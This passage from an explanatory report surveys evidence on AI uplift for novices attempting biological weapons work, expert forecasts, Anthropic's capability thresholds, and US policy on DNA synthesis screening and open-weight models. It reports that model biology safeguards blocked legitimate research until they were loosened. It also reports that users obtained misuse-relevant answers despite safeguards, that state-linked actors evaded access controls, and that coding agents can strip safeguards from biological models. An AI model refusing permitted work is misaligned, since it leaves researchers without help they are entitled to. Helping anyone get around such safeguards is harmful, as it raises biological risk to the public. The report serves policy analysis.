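The researchers also fitted a statistical model that pooled all five of the trial's tasks, including two simpler ones outside the core sequence. In this model, access to language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by an estimated 1.4, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 (a loss of about a quarter) to 2.62 (a gain of about 160 per cent). The estimated probability of a positive effect was 85.5 per cent. The researchers chose this analysis after seeing that few people had finished, so it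 is better treated as an estimate than as a test.

The upper end of that interval is just below the 2.8 that Anthropic had considered acceptable. The comparison is loose, because Anthropic scored plans for a whole project and Active Site's figure is for a single typical task. The pooled estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35). Given these results, a very large benefit from mid-2025 models is unlikely, at least for novices like these, but a modest one is quite likely.

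The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to join the separate tasks into one continuous project. But an attacker could take longer than eight weeks and might be better at using models. Forty per cent of the model group never uploaded an image for analysis, although many laboratory problems are visible. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone do the work taught them things that a chatbot's text did not.

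### The same models at a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found a far larger effect. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95 per cent confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten participants without a scientific background worked both with and without models. Another 47, who had scientific training and some programming experience, worked under only one condition.

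Both studies gave people o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so better models cannot explain the gap between their results. The difference in tasks explains much more of it. A novice can succeed on a written problem by passing on the model's answer, and the models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them. In Active Site's laboratory, participants also had to recognise a good answer, choose the materials and keep the cells alive.

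In the computer-based study, almost 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty in getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards. Opus 4 came out halfway through data collection, and only 11 per cent of participants used it, so this is weak evidence of how well ASL-3 works.

### How forecasters changed their minds

Most of the apparent changes of opinion in this debate involve different people talking about different models. In one exception, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the same people the same questions before and after they saw Active Site's results. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) reports the answers of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

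The median respondent expected 12 per cent of the internet-only group and 27 per cent of the model group to complete the core tasks. The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual results, at 30 and 40 per cent. This is a little surprising, since people who do such work would presumably know how hard it is for beginners. They may have forgotten what it was like to be a beginner, although 17 virologists are too few to say much about virologists in general.

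Sixty-five of the 77 respondents answered again after learning the results. They estimated the chance that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, that killed at least 100,000 or did $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. So the trial changed informed opinion, but not by much. That is reasonable if respondents thought novices were a small part of the danger, or that the result would soon be out of date.

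Their median estimate would rise to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that models increased the success rate from 5 to 25 per cent. But they did not expect such a large increase soon. Their median forecast for the model group's success rate was 7 per cent in a 2026 repeat and 11 per cent in a 2030 repeat.

### Wrong advice as well as unskilled hands

Active Site's result seemed to support the view that laboratory skill was the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, a team from SecureBio and RAND, challenged that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* after reviewing participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on the DNA-assembly task, which begins with choosing which pieces of DNA to use, a step people can do entirely at a computer.

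Of the 77 people with models, 60 requested materials and only 12 completed the task. According to the original analysis, 56 of the 60 requested the right materials, but many of those 56 requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. Their failures therefore looked like problems with lab work. By the reanalysis, 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong assembly method. Only the other 29 could have succeeded. The 12 who did were 41 per cent of those 29, rather than 21 per cent of the 56.

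Rodriguez and colleagues attribute part of the low uplift to mistakes by the models, which often gave incorrect advice at this stage. If bad advice was a large part of the problem, the obstacle should shrink as models improve, whereas a more accurate chatbot would change little if the only problem was a lack of hands-on skill. The team reports that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and cope better with badly written questions.

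Still, 17 of the 29 people who had the right materials and method failed. The 41 per cent success rate may also overstate how well a typical novice would do, because those who chose correctly were perhaps more able to begin with. The reanalysis gives good reason to expect more uplift if the trial were repeated with newer models, but that uplift can't be measured without running the trial again.

### What Anthropic concluded in 2026

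In January 2026, a month before Active Site published, Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* that by mid-2025 models might already be helping substantially in several areas, "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success", and that this had led to ASL-3. The 2.53 in Anthropic's planning trial fits that range, but it was a ratio of marks for written plans, all of which had critical failures. A plan's likelihood of success need not rise in proportion to its marks.

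Amodei also believed that models without safeguards were close to being able to guide someone with a science or engineering degree, but no biology degree, through the whole process of making a weapon. This was close to the timeline he had given the Senate in 2023. He thought the best objection, which he rarely heard, was that people who want to kill at random mostly lack the patience for months of careful work. He doubted that an attack would come as soon as one became widely possible, but he did not think that kind of luck was reliable enough to depend on.

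Anthropic's wording has become firmer since Opus 4. It now uses two levels, CB-1 for meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known chemical or biological weapon, and CB-2 for replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new one. In June 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capability, though DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that the company found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level knowledge could misuse the model. By September Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 did have CB-1 capability and so could provide this kind of help if nothing blocked it. Sixteen months earlier, the company had only been unable to rule out such help from Opus 4.

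Claude Fable and Claude Mythos share the same underlying models. Fable is available to the public with biology safeguards, while vetted organisations can apply for Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The safeguards have hindered legitimate work. In August, Anthropic cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce false alarms, but still barred riskier fields such as virology, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

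The dispute has since moved up to CB-2, where the evidence again comes from small groups. MCNAIR, which reviewed the decision on Mythos 5.1, objected that the human tests supporting it may have involved fewer than ten experts. In November, Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 had not reached CB-2 either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but wanted to know what result would have led Anthropic to a different decision. In one biology exercise he quotes, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No team's report in these exercises had yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

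## Restricting AI or strengthening defences: how the policy debate moved

Governments began making policy on AI and biological weapons before anyone had published a study comparing people with and without a chatbot. In 2023 the people warning about the risk mostly wanted both restrictions on AI and stronger defences. The MIT researchers who ran the classroom exercise called for outside experts to test models before release and for DNA makers to screen every order. Amodei asked the Senate for mandatory testing of powerful models. Both cited evidence of what chatbots could do, but that evidence could not show how much more help chatbots gave than the internet already did.

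### What became of the 2023 executive order

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI that took up both requests. Developers of the most powerful models had to give the government the results of their safety tests, and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had to write a framework for DNA synthesis screening. The testing requirement was a mild restriction, because companies had to report their results but did not have to meet any particular standard.

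OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* followed in April 2024, and OSTP said it would help "manage the risks of AI". Under the framework, anyone spending federal life-sciences research money on synthetic DNA, or on machines that make it, would have to buy from companies that followed the screening rules.

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting requirement. His administration wanted to remove barriers to AI innovation, and evidence about uplift played no visible part in the decision.

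The screening framework lasted a little longer. Parts of it were due to take effect on 26 April 2025, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Understanding and Implementing Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Policies in the US*. On 5 May, Trump signed an order on the safety of biological research that told agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office. The order was mainly about risky laboratory experiments, so the framework stalled for reasons largely unrelated to chatbots. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) describes the path forward as uncertain. The replacement was due in August 2025 but took until November 2026.

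### The marginal risk argument

In 2024 the policy debate centred on open-weight models. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that the case for limiting them should depend on their marginal risk, meaning the misuse risk they add beyond closed models or existing technologies such as web search. Marginal risk is close to uplift, but its baseline also includes closed models, so an open model adds little if closed ones already give an attacker the same help.

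*Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the six steps of a full analysis. The analyst specifies the threat, works out the existing risk and the existing defences without open models, gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the assumptions and uncertainties. By this standard, the MIT exercise described a threat but gave no evidence of added risk, because it had no internet-only group. Kapoor and colleagues found the research on biological weapons and several other kinds of misuse insufficient to establish the added risk, which is different from finding that the risk is low.

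The US Commerce Department used the same reasoning in July 2024, in a report on open-weight models required by Biden's order. The department judged the evidence too limited either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently, so it advised the government not to restrict open weights for now, but to monitor the risks and be ready to act.

The argument also came up in the debate over SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, including mass casualties from biological weapons. Its final text included its own marginal risk test, which excluded harms if the model had only supplied information that an ordinary person could reasonably have found elsewhere. Opponents still objected that the danger was speculative, and that developers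 of open-weight models might be held responsible for what others did with modified copies.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted rules informed by empirical study of AI systems and objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost. It is hard to say how much the biological evidence mattered. The null results from RAND and OpenAI suited the opponents, but much of the AI industry also opposed the bill because it would have increased companies' legal liability.

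The main reply to the marginal risk argument is that nobody can recall a model once its files are public. Kapoor and colleagues themselves call open release "irreversible" and note that developers cannot by default see how people use the copies. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers, for example, run on its own systems, so they could not block misuse of a copy of Claude on someone else's computer. If a worrying result arrives a year after release, the maker of a closed model can tighten its safeguards, but the maker of an open-weight model can only stop distributing it. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) had therefore argued that some future models might be too dangerous to release openly, at least at first.

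Using the previous open-weight model as the baseline for each new one can also hide a growing risk. If each model improved an attacker's chances by 5 per cent over the one before, no single release would look alarming, but after ten of them the chances would be about 1.6 times what they were (1.05<sup>10</sup> ≈ 1.63). Comparing every model with the internet alone, as uplift studies do, would reveal the accumulated change.

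Researchers have not settled these problems. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still supports the comparison with existing tools, but reports that most evaluations do not make it systematically. It adds that a comparison made at release cannot establish how much harm a model will eventually do, because users can modify the model later. The marginal risk argument is a good guide to what researchers should measure, but it is less help to a government that has to decide before the measurements exist, because someone must then choose whether missing evidence counts for or against release.

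### What experts expected from safeguards

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, was the largest survey of expert opinion on the subject. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 top generalist forecasters, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic in 2028 would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3 per cent, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. Some other AI capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount.

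Most participants thought AI would not match the virologists until after 2030, but the institute and SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also reached a second capability on the list, strong performance on long-form questions about biological threats.

The survey doesn't quite show that experts now put the annual risk at 1.5 per cent. People who expected the result after 2030 may have reasoned that if it came by early 2026, progress in general would be very fast. They might have given a different number after seeing how o3 achieved the result and what it still could not do. The institute's later panel, which learned the results of the Active Site trial, gave a median of only 0.2 per cent for a similar disaster in 2028. That panel included different people and many more generalist forecasters, so the two figures do not show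 that anyone changed their mind, but they do suggest that the 1.5 per cent should be treated with caution.

The institute also asked about safeguards, using a more extreme scenario in which AI enabled half of non-experts to produce a living virus. The median expert put the risk at 1.25 per cent in that scenario. The estimate fell to 0.4 per cent if leading models were required to stay closed and were protected against jailbreaks, and if DNA makers in major economies were legally required to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures together would remove about nine-tenths of the added risk (0.85 of 0.95 percentage points).

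Both sides of the debate can cite this result. The experts expected DNA screening to help a lot, but the scenario's model safeguards also ruled out open-weight releases of the most capable models, which goes well beyond improving refusals. The scenario was also much further from reality than the virology test, since few novices in the Active Site trial completed the core tasks, with or without models. The 0.4 per cent figure is a judgement about measures that nobody had tried together.

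### Screening gains support for several reasons

In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, whose biosecurity section favoured defence. The plan called for every institution with federal research funding to use DNA suppliers that screen orders and verify customers, and for this requirement to be enforced rather than left to voluntary promises. It also proposed that suppliers share data to identify malicious customers, and that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate leading models for national security risks, including biological ones. Elsewhere, the plan encouraged open-weight models. It warned that AI could give malicious actors new ways to make harmful pathogens, but cited no measurement of uplift.

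Screening had plenty of other support by then. Five Republicans and five Democrats in Congress signed a letter urging the White House to make it mandatory, according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, published by the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute, argues that a legal requirement would favour companies that already meet US standards, because those unwilling to comply would lose access to the world's largest market. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the political momentum to national security concerns in both parties, support from the industry and a series of biosecurity incidents. AI made the subject more urgent, but politicians could support screening for reasons unrelated to it.

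### State laws on frontier AI

After the federal government stopped requiring AI companies to report their tests, the states took the lead. Newsom had asked a group of experts for advice after his veto, and Bommasani was one of the two lead writers of their report. In the final version, published in June 2025, the group wrote that evidence of models contributing to biological and other weapons risks from novices had grown even since the March draft. They relied heavily on the companies' own tests, such as those behind ASL-3. Newer evidence clearly affected policy here, although it did not come from a laboratory trial.

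California then passed SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Since January 2026 it has required large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires companies to publish safety frameworks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

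These laws rely mainly on disclosure and, in Illinois, on audits. California's law makes it easier to see whether a company is following its own safety policy, but leaves most decisions about restriction to the company. It doesn't set a maximum level of biological capability or prohibit open-weight releases.

### The case for restriction

Supporters of restriction can point out that a company can block dangerous answers on the day it releases a model, whereas a new vaccine takes much longer and mainly reduces the harm after an attack has begun. The possible losses are also unequal, because an unnecessary safeguard inconveniences researchers but companies can relax it, as Anthropic did in August 2026, while nobody can undo a pandemic or an open-weight release.

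The evidence on intent is less reassuring than it was in 2024, when sceptics emphasised how rarely terrorists had used biological weapons. In September 2026 Anthropic disclosed five cases since December 2025 in which it had stopped people from using its models in ways that could support biological weapons development. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) reports that in two of these cases, researchers wanted help with experiments that make dangerous viruses more dangerous. Anthropic did not regard the cases as evidence of an imminent threat from Claude, but it concluded that states of concern were linked to significant research of this kind and routinely evaded its access controls.

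That conclusion supports monitoring, since Anthropic could detect these users only because it ran the model. It also shows that a company's controls are imperfect and that a biologist's motives are hard to judge. The cases involved researchers and states more than the unskilled loners who were the main concern in the 2023 debate.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, surveyed over 100 national security specialists that month, Bettelheim and Owens also report. Seventy per cent thought that AI meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. That figure includes people who only expect the risk to rise, so it doesn't show how many thought current models already increase it. Tom Inglesby, director of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, wants the public to know that someone is reviewing the most powerful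 American models for serious national security risks. AI companies currently consult the government on such risks voluntarily.

The main drawback of restrictions is that they hinder scientific research. In August 2026 RAND published nine measures against AI-enabled biological attacks, including protection for some biological data and tools that researchers now share freely. Steph Guerra, the report's lead author, proposed giving legitimate scientists tiered access to the most sensitive data. According to *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026), she also said that AI had not yet crossed "most dangerous thresholds". This can be an argument for waiting, but supporters of restriction see it as a chance to act in time.

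### The case for defence

Defences such as vaccines work equally well whether an attacker got help from a guarded chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook. Disease surveillance and hospital preparedness also help against natural outbreaks and laboratory accidents, so money spent on them is not wasted if uplift turns out to be small. RAND's report treats preparedness as a deterrent, presumably because an attack that is likely to fail is less attractive.

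AI companies have adopted part of this argument. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (June 2026) has five parts: giving trusted defenders access to advanced models, speeding up work on vaccines and other medical countermeasures, building early-warning systems, improving diagnosis and response, and measuring the results. OpenAI expects biological capabilities to keep spreading, and wants defenders to benefit before less responsible people can use similar systems for harm. The plan also mentions better masks and cleaner air.

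The plan still includes restrictions. OpenAI would vet the institutions that use its stronger biological models, monitor them where appropriate and keep the power to withdraw access. The company also acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, factories and public health agencies, which it does not control. The plan gives no budget or deadlines, so it is better evidence of a change in emphasis than of any improvement in defences.

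*Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, written by Righetti, Lukosiute and Black for the AI governance research organisation GovAI, focuses on specialised AI models trained on biological data rather than chatbots. Some developers of these models build in safeguards before releasing the weights. The paper argues that coding agents, which can write software and carry out long tasks, are making such safeguards easier for non-specialists to undo. It says protections that rely on coding being difficult "may have a limited shelf life".

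Righetti and colleagues conclude that physical checks such as DNA synthesis screening become more important as digital ones weaken, because a coding agent cannot get round physical checks as easily. They demonstrated the problem on one model, and thought its actual misuse risk was probably low. They also want some tighter restrictions, including vetted access to powerful biological models and to the most dangerous new datasets. More than 100 researchers have endorsed testing such models for safety before release, but developers have done this for fewer than 2.5 per cent of releases.

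Kapoor and Bommasani made a broader case in November 2026 with Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who had also worked on the marginal risk paper. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, they call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. In 2024 the case against limiting open models relied heavily on the lack of evidence of added risk. The case for resilience is more robust because it would still hold if a trial found substantial uplift.

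But it would not show that resilience is enough. Much of the work is slow, and governments may neglect it again once public attention moves on. Someone who expects dangerous models within a year or two could agree with everything the three authors say about resilience and still want restrictions in the meantime.

### Agreement on DNA screening

The two sides agree most clearly on DNA synthesis screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening and record-keeping mandatory. Esvelt and Sandbrink, who had warned about AI in 2023, also signed, as did Kapoor, who had questioned the evidence for such warnings. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), published by the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, reproduces the text. The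 signatories call the evidence about present-day threats "genuinely mixed" and write that support for screening "does not depend on any particular view of AI". They do not ask for limits on AI models, which probably made it easier for so many people to sign.

The White House issued its long-delayed replacement for the 2024 framework on 5 November 2026. Recipients of federal life-sciences funding will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that these suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and use screening systems that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has checked. Researchers can lose federal funding for up to five years for violations. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

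The rule is stricter than the one it replaces, but it covers only federally funded work, and a future president could revise it. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, wants Congress to extend screening to the whole market. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 in the Senate and H.R. 10197 in the House, would provide a basis for this, and NTI hopes a combined version will become law early in the Congress that begins in January 2027.

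Drew Endy, a Stanford bioengineer who signed the June letter, called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one measure among many. She wanted more resources for vaccines, hospital readiness and other preparations for natural or deliberate pandemics.
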